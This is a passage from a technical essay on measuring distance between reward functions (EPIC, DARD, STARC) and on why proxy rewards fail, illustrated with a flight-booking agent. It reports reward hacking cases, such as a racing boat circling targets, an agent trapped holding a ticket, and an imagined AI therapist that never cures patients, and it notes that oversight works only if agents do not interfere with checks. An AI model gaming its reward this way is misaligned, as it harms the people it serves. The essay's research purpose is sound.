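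$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the designer gives a potential $\Phi$ of 10 to the state in which the booking agent has a flight on hold, and 0 to all other states. When the agent places a hold, it earns an extra $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If it leaves that state on the next step, by buying the ticket or releasing the hold, it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, cancelling the gain. If it keeps the hold for one more step, it loses 0.9 for the delay and 8.1 on leaving, after discounting, which also adds up to 9. Over infinitely many steps, the discounted extra terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever policy the agent follows. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where the potential is the same in every state.

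Designers use shaping because frequent small rewards make learning easier. A plain bonus of 9 for placing a hold could cause problems, since the agent could collect it repeatedly by placing and releasing holds, much as the boat in OpenAI's racing game circled its targets. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any added term other than potential shaping will change the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

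Redistribution over next states is the remaining change. Suppose that after a day's wait the fare is equally likely to fall or rise. One reward function gives 4 if it falls and 0 if it rises, while another gives 2 in either case. Waiting has an expected reward of 2 under both, so they rank policies alike. In symbols, two functions differ by redistribution if

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_1(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R_2(s,a,S')]$$

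for every state $s$ and action $a$. Rewards for steps that can never happen drop out of these averages, so they can take any value. But the equality depends on the odds. If the fare fell three times out of four, the first function would value waiting at 3 and the second still at 2. Scaling and shaping are harmless in every environment, whereas a given redistribution is harmless only where the transition probabilities make the averages match.

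Skalse and Abate proved that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Most of the numbers in a reward function therefore carry no information about goals. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of $32 \times 4 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ numbers, but only $32 \times 3 = 96$ dimensions remain after removing shaping and redistribution.

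This suggests measuring the distance in three steps. Canonicalisation replaces each function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only in harmless ways. Normalisation then divides each representative by its size, so that scale no longer matters. The last step is to measure the distance between the results. For a one-shot choice, canonicalising can be as simple as subtracting the average. The traveller's 9, 7 and 1 become 3.33, 1.33 and −4.67, and the price-minimising agent's −420, −310 and −240 become −96.7, 13.3 and 83.3. Once each list is divided by its $L_2$ length, the distance between them is about 1.96 on a scale from 0 (same ranking) to 2 (exactly opposed). The agent with 90, 70 and 10 is at distance 0 from the traveller.

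### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues put forward the first distance of this type for decisions in sequence, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. They wanted a measure that would stay valid if the environment changed after training, so their canonicalisation ignores the transition probabilities altogether:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

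Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. Shaping disappears because its effects cancel. If the potential of $s$ rises by 1, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ falls by 1, and so does the average $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$, which the formula subtracts. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ likewise cancels the effect of the potential of $s'$, and the final term removes constant shifts.

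EPIC then combines normalising and measuring by taking the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

A small grid world shows why it is useful to measure distance independently of the environment. In one reward function the middle row is a path, and in another it runs beside a cliff with a penalty of 4. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both functions have the same best policy, and the rollout method could wrongly treat them as equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under the cliff reward takes a detour that lowers the reward by 1 but avoids the risk of falling. EPIC puts the two functions 0.27 apart without anyone training an agent in the slippery environment.

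The measured distance depends on the distribution of steps the researcher samples, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. They built a reward function named Mirage to defeat their own measure. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The distance was 0.00005 when they sampled an expert's routes, which never go near the spot, and 0.017 when they sampled random movements. A mixture of the two reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible steps. In this example, a principal who sampled only an agent's good behaviour during testing would get the distance of 0.00005.

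EPIC also comes with a bound on regret. If the principal holds $R_1$ and the agent follows the best policy for $R_2$, then her regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

where $\|R_1\|_2$ measures the overall size of her rewards. The constant $K$ has to be large enough that neither party's best policy ever takes a step more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does. Her regret must therefore approach zero as the distance does, even in environments that nobody has tested.

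The bound is loose at realistic distances. If the earlier example with 32 states and 4 actions has $\gamma = 0.95$ and every reward is either 1 or −1, all returns lie between −20 and 20, so regret cannot exceed 40. With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as high as 4,096, which makes the bound at least 1.3 million times the distance. The bound is then below 40 only when the distance is below about 0.00003.

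### DARD

To canonicalise a reward function, EPIC needs its value for steps between arbitrary pairs of states, including impossible steps. A handwritten reward function may give sensible values for impossible steps, but a learned one's values are likely to be arbitrarily wrong because nothing in its training data resembles those steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

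Their alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could really follow:

$$C_P(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ follows from $s$ and $S''$ follows from $s'$ under the transition probabilities $P$. The rest of the procedure is the same as in EPIC. As a check, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible steps and is random noise on impossible ones. In their simulation of an agent dodging bouncing balls, EPIC placed it about 0.6 from the true reward, and DARD placed it at 0.

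DARD gives up protection against changes in the environment in exchange for this accuracy. That is a reasonable trade for a robot arm, since its physics will not change between the laboratory and the factory, but it seems a worse one for a booking agent, because airlines change their schedules and rules. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where all nearby steps earn almost the same reward, as happens with smooth rewards and short time steps. The comparison then reflects mostly noise.

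Skalse and colleagues make the more basic objection that DARD can still include impossible steps, because the last term of its formula pairs $S'$ with an $S''$ that came from a different state. In their example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions are zero on every step of the cycle and differ only on steps that never occur. All policies earn zero under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive. These papers also contain no regret bound for DARD, so a small DARD distance gives a principal evidence of low regret but no guarantee.

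### STARC

Skalse and colleagues went on to define a whole family of distances, which they call Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, metrics. Their canonicalisation function $c$ has to be linear and must remove both shaping and redistribution, so that $c(R_1) = c(R_2)$ exactly when the two functions differ only in those ways. EPIC and DARD are designed to remove shaping alone. With a norm $n$ to measure size and a metric $m$ to measure distance, a STARC metric is

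$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

If a reward function's canonical form is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good under that reward function. In that case, the canonical form stays at zero instead of being divided by its size.

The most practical choice of $c$ is value-adjusted levelling. The researcher picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and uses the same one for both reward functions. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. Then

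$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

The expression gives the expected gain from taking action $a$ once and then returning to $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of the action. For the three flights, a random booking is worth 5.67 to the traveller on average, so the direct flight has an advantage of 3.33 and the overnight flight has an advantage of −4.67. These are the centred numbers from the earlier calculation.

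The averaging over $S'$ takes care of redistribution. Shaping cancels because adding a potential $\Phi$ to the reward lowers the value of each state by exactly $\Phi(s)$:

$$\begin{aligned} R' - V'(s) + \gamma V'(s') &= \big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] \\ &= R - V(s) + \gamma V(s'). \end{aligned}$$

Value-adjusted levelling depends on the environment, but the researcher does not need to know the transition probabilities. Running the environment and observing what happens is enough, and this is possible wherever reinforcement learning is. Researchers doing theoretical work can also use a "minimal" canonicalisation, which picks the smallest of all equivalent reward functions. It gives tighter bounds but is harder to compute.

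Estimates from samples can be badly off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The correct distance is 0, but their estimate was about 0.9, probably because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so all random error increases the estimate. The estimate for a negated copy was 1.7, and the other test functions fell between the two in the expected order. Such estimates may be usable for comparing several agents on one task, but a principal can conclude little from a single one.

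### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues set two conditions that a distance has to meet before it can stand in for regret. Let the principal hold $R_1$ and the agent optimise $R_2$, with $J_1$ and $J_2$ as the expected returns under each. A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all reward functions and for any two policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \geq J_2(\pi_1)$,

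$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

In delegation, $\pi_1$ could be the way the traveller books trips now, and $\pi_2$ whatever the agent changes it to. She knows only that $\pi_2$ scores at least as high as $\pi_1$ under the agent's reward function. The left side is how much she loses from the change, and the term in brackets is her range, the gap between the best and worst she could get. Soundness therefore guarantees that if the distance is small, she loses at most a small share of her range. This guarantee also covers an agent that has only partly optimised its policy, which EPIC's original bound does not.

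Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A "distance" of 1 between any two different reward functions is sound, since nobody can lose more than the whole range, but it is useless. The second condition, completeness, excludes it. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that for any two reward functions one can find policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \geq J_2(\pi_1)$ and

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \geq L \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

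When the distance is large, there must be some change of policy that the agent would accept and that leaves the principal much worse off. A further clause requires the distance to be zero when all policies are equally good under both functions. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no fixed distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC metrics avoid this problem because they depend on the environment. Where actions have no effect, every reward function has a canonical form of zero, so all the distances are zero too.

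Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. They also prove that any two distances with both properties are equivalent up to constants. The argument takes one line. If $d_a$ is complete and $d_b$ is sound, then the worst-case loss as a share of the range is at least $L_a d_a$ and at most $U_b d_b$, which gives

$$d_a(R_1,R_2) \leq \frac{U_b}{L_a}\, d_b(R_1,R_2),$$

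and the same holds with the roles reversed. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics substantially. That conclusion is right for worst-case regret as they define it, though they grant that their definition is a strong one and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. Equivalence up to constants is also a loose relation. Two STARC metrics must agree on which agents are at distance zero, but they can disagree on which of two misaligned agents is closer to the principal.

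### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC has a regret bound but fails both conditions, because its bound is relative to the size of the principal's rewards rather than to her range. Suppose the traveller's agent has to choose between a quiet hotel and a lively one in the same town. She values the quiet one at 1 and the lively one at −1, and the agent's values are the reverse. The traveller and the agent also both assign 100 to good weather and −100 to bad weather, which are equally likely whichever hotel the agent picks.

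The weather dominates both reward functions, so they are almost perfectly correlated. With all states and actions counted equally, the EPIC distance is about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agent picks the lively hotel, and the traveller loses 2, the full amount at stake in the decision. If the weather is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the distance shrinks to 0.0012 and the loss stays the same. EPIC's bound still holds, because the weather increases $\|R_1\|_2$ as much as it lowers the distance. With value-adjusted levelling, the weather averages out to zero, and the two reward functions are at the maximum distance.

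Skalse and colleagues prove that reward functions with this problem exist in every environment. They argue that a principal wants to know what share of the attainable reward she might lose, which seems right for a fixed environment. But EPIC has some merit when the environment could vary. If the hotels were in different towns with different weather, the agent's strong preference for sunshine would serve the traveller well, and its opposite taste in hotels would hardly matter. EPIC's small distance is a fair description of how well the agent would serve her across many possible environments, but it is misleading about the one she is in.

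EPIC is not complete either. Suppose that only one action in one state is ever rewarded. The first reward function gives a reward of 1 if the action leads back to the same state and a small positive reward if it leads elsewhere, and the second does the reverse. Under both functions, it is best to take that action as early and as often as possible, so they rank policies the same way in every environment, but their EPIC distance is still positive.

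### Reading the bound as a principal

The constant $U$ depends on the environment, and its derivation shows how. If two standardised reward functions differ by at most $\delta$ on any step, the expected returns of a policy under the two can differ by at most

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent can overvalue the policy it chooses and undervalue a better one, so the loss can reach $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This loss must then be converted back into a share of the principal's range, and for most norms the conversion factor depends on the transition probabilities. Normalising by the range itself and measuring distance by the largest difference on any step avoids this conversion. The loss, as a share of the range, is then at most $U = 2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $U$ is 40, so the distance has to be below 1/40 before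 the bound rules out losing the whole range. The same distance therefore gives a weaker guarantee for tasks in which the distant future matters more.

The bound also gives the loss only as a share of the range, so the traveller must know separately how large the range is. With all three flights on sale, she lost 8 out of a range of 8 by using the price-minimising agent. Once the overnight flight had sold out, she lost 2 out of a range of 2. Both losses equal the full range, but in the second case she was right to delegate.

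Another obstacle is that somebody has to write down $R_1$. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely possible outside benchmarks, which is close to LaCroix's objection to measuring misalignment. The triangle inequality partly helps. If the principal has a stand-in for her true reward and knows that it is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then the distance from the agent's reward to her true reward is at most its distance to the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. She still needs a way to determine $\epsilon$. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions that different methods have learned, on the grounds that a large cluster is more likely to be correct. That helps only if the methods do not share a mistake, and they may well share one if they all learn from the same people's ratings.

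### One distance, different losses

Soundness and completeness both concern the worst pair of policies, whereas an agent actually makes particular choices from particular options. Suppose a principal values three options at 1, 0 and −1. Agent A values them at 0, 1 and −1, and agent B at 1, −1 and 0. Each list already averages zero and has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the correlation with the principal's list is 1/2 for both agents. Both are therefore at distance

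$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

on the scale from 0 to 2.

The two agents also have the same worst case, a loss of 1.5 out of a range of 2. Agent A is indifferent between the first option and a coin toss between the other two, and switching from the first option to the coin toss would take the principal from 1 to −0.5. Agent B is indifferent between the third option and a coin toss between the first two, and switching from the coin toss to the third option would take her from 0.5 to −1. No pair of policies gives a larger loss with either agent. Since the distance is 1 and the loss is three-quarters of the range, $U$ must be at least 0.75 here, and a principal who knew only the distance could not rule out losing that much.

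Her actual loss depends on which options she leaves open. With all three available, A takes the second and she loses 1, which is half her range, while B takes the first and she loses nothing. If she removes the first option, A takes the second, which is now the best she can get, while B takes the third and she loses 1. The table lists every delegation set that leaves the agent a choice, with the distance recalculated over the remaining options.

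| Options open | Distance to A | Loss with A | Distance to B | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First and second | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principal can make A harmless by forbidding it the second option, and she can safely let B choose from all three. The distance of 1 does not show this difference, because it does not record where in her ranking the disagreement lies. A disagrees with her about the top of the ranking, and B about the bottom. A disagreement at the bottom does no harm as long as the top option stays available, as in Gleave and colleagues' example of the agent that misbehaves only once the top option is gone.

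When only two options are available, the distance recalculated over them predicts the loss, because the principal and agent can only agree or disagree about which is better. The first row shows that this no longer holds with three or more options. A principal who intends to restrict her agent should therefore measure the distance over the options she will permit, then check which of them the agent ranks first. She cannot repeat the measurement for options that disappear after she delegates, such as a flight that sells out while the agent is comparing fares. Simulations would be needed to test whether typical distances track typical losses in larger environments.

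## Why a small measured gap can hide a large loss

A proxy reward function can look close to the true one without being close under a STARC metric. It may omit one feature out of a hundred, differ from the true function in a single number, or predict nearly all of the principal's choices. Researchers have built models in which each of these kinds of proxy leads to very large losses. These results are compatible with the soundness of STARC metrics, though showing this takes some calculation.

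### Proxies that leave out a feature

Suppose an agent books the traveller's hotels and has 2 units of money per night to divide between location and cleanliness. Her utility is $\ln p + \ln q$, where $p$ goes to location and $q$ to cleanliness. The best split is 1 and 1, for a utility of 0. The agent's proxy contains only $\ln p$, so it keeps moving money from cleanliness to location. Her utility falls to −1.66 at $q = 0.1$ and −3.92 at $q = 0.01$, and it keeps falling without limit as $q$ approaches 0.

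Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such a loss is unlimited in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the principal values $L$ features of the world, and more of each is always better, but the features compete for limited resources. The proxy covers only $J < L$ of them, and the agent gradually changes the world to increase the proxy. If this process converges, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards.

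Two conditions make the loss unlimited. First, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ to the principal must form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can push a feature up or down forever without the state becoming impossible or worth less than $u$. This condition typically holds when features have diminishing returns or rising costs. It fails if the traveller would always trade a unit of cleanliness for a unit of location, because then the agent's reallocation leaves her no worse off. Second, an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If her utility were $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{q}$, it would drop from 2 to 1.41 when cleanliness got no money, and could fall no further.

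Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. An agent rewarded only for revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four stand at 5, so a designer who checked early would see the proxy working well. The total then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

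A STARC distance can be small in cases like this because soundness limits the loss only as a share of the principal's range. Suppose there are 100 features with logarithmic utility and a budget of 100 units. Each feature is either in order, with utility 0, or ruined, with utility −1,000, and the proxy omits one of them. Over all combinations, the proxy and the true utility have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$, so their distance is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2. The agent ruins the omitted feature and spends that feature's share of the budget on the other 99, which gain about 0.01 each. The principal loses 999. This is only 1% of her range of 100,000, but most of that range consists of outcomes in which dozens of features are ruined, which neither she nor the agent would ever choose.

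As in Gleave and colleagues' Mirage example, the distance also depends on which outcomes are being compared. If the traveller compares only hotels that are equally clean, her utility and the proxy differ by a constant, and the distance is exactly 0. Over the four splits that leave 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 for cleanliness, the distance is 1.89.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the agent hold every feature omitted from the proxy at its starting level, so that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the principal. This is difficult because the agent would have to protect many features that nobody has listed.

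The other remedy is for the principal to check at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the agent off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, since an agent could wreck an omitted feature between two checks for a tiny gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which sacrifices omitted features only as much as it must to raise the rewarded ones. The principal should then reward the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility she gains per extra unit of resources. For the hotel these are $1/p$ and $1/q$. If the agent currently spends 1.5 on location and 0.5 on cleanliness, the sensitivities are 0.67 and 2, so she should reward cleanliness. She must intervene again when both reach 1, because after that the same proxy harms her. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly relative to how often she checks and doesn't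 interfere with the checks. If she combines the two remedies, rewarding the most and least sensitive features while the agent holds the rest constant, the process converges on her best outcome.

### Means rewarded as ends

A proxy can also fail because it rewards steps towards the principal's goal, even if it covers everything she cares about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in a model with three states, which fits the booking agent. In the first state the agent searches for a suitable fare, and the traveller's reward is 0. Each search has a small probability $\epsilon$ of success, which leads to the second state, where the agent has a ticket on hold. Each step on hold gives the traveller a reward of $-1$. The agent can keep the hold or buy the ticket. Buying leads to the third state, which has a reward of $M$, and the agent then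 starts searching for the next trip.

Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$. An agent that always moves on earns an average of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon} \approx 0.19$$

per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to keep the first ticket on hold forever, for an average of −1. Now suppose the proxy rewards a hold with 1 instead of −1, because a hold is usually a sign of progress. Keeping the hold earns 1 per step under the proxy, and moving on earns only about 0.21, since the agent would spend 98% of its time searching. It never buys a ticket, and the traveller loses her entire range. In this example any reward above 0.198 for the hold is enough to trap the agent.

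Whether the two reward functions are close depends on the measure. Their raw values are nearly the same, and the EPIC distance between them is also small when all states are counted equally. For STARC, the table uses value-adjusted levelling, with an agent that acts at random as the reference and long-run averages instead of discounted sums.

| Proxy's reward for a hold | EPIC distance (0 to 1) | STARC distance (0 to 2) | Traveller's average reward |
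|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the true value) | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.81 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.99 | −1 |

The STARC distance is large because it depends on the consequences of actions. Buying a ticket that is on hold has an advantage of 1.09 over the random policy's average under the traveller's reward function, but −0.89 under the last proxy in the table. The reward of 20, which dominates the raw comparison, has little effect on the STARC distance because the agent can collect it so rarely. In the middle row, the distance is already 1.36 while the traveller still loses nothing, so a principal who watched only the agent's behaviour would have no warning before the threshold.

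Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as conflating reward with value. The value of a state includes the rewards it leads to, so a hold is worth 18.6 more than searching even though its own reward is −1. If the proxy is a weighted average of reward and value, a weight of about 6% on value traps the agent in this example. They prove that any positive weight $\beta$ traps the agent if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Their proof uses $M > 9/\beta^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta/3$, so for a weight of 1% it requires a goal worth more than 90,000 and a chance of success below 1 in 300.

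The traveller could safely encourage progress by rewarding changes in value, which is potential shaping with value as the potential. The trap comes from rewarding the agent for as long as it stays in a promising state.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high rewards are hard to repeat and valuable but unrewarded intermediate states are easy to repeat. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder that leads to a key. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has patients resist their compulsions for a minute at a time but never builds up to a cure, because a cured patient would generate no further reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state model, and they leave a general version to future work.

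### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The hold example suggests asking whether some imperfect proxies are safe however an agent optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward function and the principal's are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy's return while worsening the principal's. Otherwise they are unhackable. Two functions that rank all policies in the same order are unhackable, and so is any pair in which one function is constant. The remaining question is whether any other pairs are unhackable.

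They illustrate this with a robot that can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. For each of their four pairs of reward functions, the table shows the distance between the two functions over the eight possible sets of rooms and the most the principal can lose if the robot fully optimises the proxy.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Distance (0 to 2) | Largest loss |
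|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 0.61 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.92 | 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 0.43 | 0 |

The last pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, while the principal prefers the kitchen. But a robot that fully optimises the proxy cleans all three rooms, so she loses nothing. The first pair is unhackable, but the robot may leave her kitchen dirty because the proxy gives the same reward whether or not the kitchen is cleaned.

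Even the unhackable pairs in this table become hackable once the robot can randomise. In the first pair, cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom every other day is worth 1.5 to the principal and 0.5 by the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 by either measure, so switching to it raises the proxy reward but leaves the principal worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the policy set includes all random policies, two non-constant reward functions that are unhackable must rank all policies alike. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these visit counts. If the two directions differ, some small change in policy raises expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. The result still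 holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because small changes in every direction are still possible within those sets.

The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. So for non-constant functions and random policies, a pair is hackable if and only if its distance is positive. The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because it applies to a proxy at distance 0.001 as much as to one at distance 1.9. The soundness bound distinguishes these cases by limiting how much the principal can lose in each.

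With a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, some unhackable proxies nearly always exist. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward function until it rates two policies equally, just before it would reverse their ranking. The result is coarser than the original but doesn't contradict it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-constant reward function ranks the policies either in one order or in exactly the reverse, so no intermediate ranking exists.

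The same paper extends the definition from wrong goals to wrong beliefs. An agent may have the principal's exact reward function, so that the reward distance is zero, and still reverse the ranking of two policies because its model of the world is imperfect. This can be unavoidable even with finite policy sets.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that an agent would hardly ever find. One example is solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which scores low on the proxy and high for the principal. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. But they conclude that no reward function for a narrow task can safely stand in for a person's broad values under unlimited optimisation, so the principal has to limit either the available policies or the optimisation.

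### Learned rewards: small error, large regret

Developers often learn a reward function from people's ratings or choices and judge it by its error on held-out data. This error is averaged over the situations in the data, but the agent seeks out the situation with the highest score. Suppose a learned function rates the traveller's direct and one-stop flights correctly, at 9 and 7, but gives the overnight flight 12 instead of 1. If overnight flights make up one in a thousand of the training examples, the average error is only 0.011. Yet the agent books the overnight flight every time, and the traveller loses 8, the full difference between her best and worst flights.

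Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is a general problem. For a given data distribution that covers every case, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But for any error level a developer fixes in advance, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. In the example, the overnight flight has to gain at least 8 points on the direct one to rank first, so an average error below 0.008 would have ruled this out. If overnight flights were one in a million, the error would have to be below 0.000008. The distance between the true and learned functions over the three flights is 1.89 in either case, because it doesn't depend on how often each flight appears in the data.

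More data would fix the error about the overnight flight, but some errors persist with unlimited data. A common method infers rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events, assuming that people compare only the rewards within each sequence. In Marklund and colleagues' model, people also consider where a sequence leads, so they prefer one that ends with a ticket on hold to one that ends with more searching. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This learned reward predicts the choices perfectly, so no test on further choices of this kind can reveal a problem.

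In the three-state model, an agent that optimises this function keeps its first ticket on hold forever. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this happens whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01, so the purchase does not have to be very valuable. With $M = 20$, the STARC distance between the learned function and the true one is 1.998, almost the maximum. Longer sequences would produce a mixture of reward and value, but as the example showed, a small share of value can be enough to cause this behaviour.

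*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about reward models for language models. Developers usually train these on pairwise preferences between answers. The gap between the learned and the true scores can be arbitrarily large even when the model fits the preferences as well as possible. Some of this gap is harmless. For example, adding 100 to the score of every answer to one question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the answer that the language model should give. A principal should worry about errors that differ between answers to the same question, but can't tell from the total error how much of it is of this kind.

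### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Better learning methods are also limited by what behaviour can reveal. Suppose the traveller always books the direct flight when all three are on sale. That choice fits her true rewards of 9, 7 and 1, but it fits rewards of 9, 1 and 7 equally well. The two reward functions are 1.44 apart. An agent that learned the second function would book the overnight flight once the direct one sold out.

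Mistakes can make behaviour more informative. If she chooses each flight with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, she books the direct flight $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the one-stop and $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ times as often as the overnight. An observer with enough data could calculate both differences in reward from these ratios. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how precisely each kind of data determines the reward function, a question they call partial identifiability. In a Markov decision process, noisy choices of this kind determine it up to potential shaping and redistribution. STARC metrics ignore both changes, so a method with unlimited data could bring the distance to zero in that environment. Purely optimal behaviour is compatible with far more reward functions, as the example with the direct flight shows.

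The calculation works only if the observer knows how the traveller makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the observer cannot learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns reward functions into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. The traveller's bookings fit a rational planner with her true rewards. They also fit a planner that always picks the worst option, with all her rewards negated, and a planner that books direct flights out of habit, whatever the rewards are.

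Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations does not exclude the odd ones, because some of the odd ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. One of these attributes to the person the reward function $-R$, which is at the maximum distance from $R$. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore cannot narrow the range of possible distances until the observer adds an assumption about how the person errs. People often make such assumptions about each other, for instance that a traveller who complains about a bad night did not want one. Most of these assumptions are probably sound, but the measured distance can be no more reliable than they are.

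The problem also arises in the other direction, when a principal studies an AI agent's bookings to infer its goals. She cannot tell from them whether it wanted the overnight flight or searched badly. She can test the agent with different sets of available flights, which is harder to do with a person. This would rule out many combinations of goals and mistakes, but not those that fit all its behaviour.

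### Restraining the optimiser

If the principal can't be sure that the distance is small, she can limit how hard the agent optimises. The usual method for language models starts from a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and penalises departures from it. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a penalty factor $\lambda$, the best policy for a reward function $r$ is

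$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $y$ is an answer and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to the base model, and a small one lets the reward take over.

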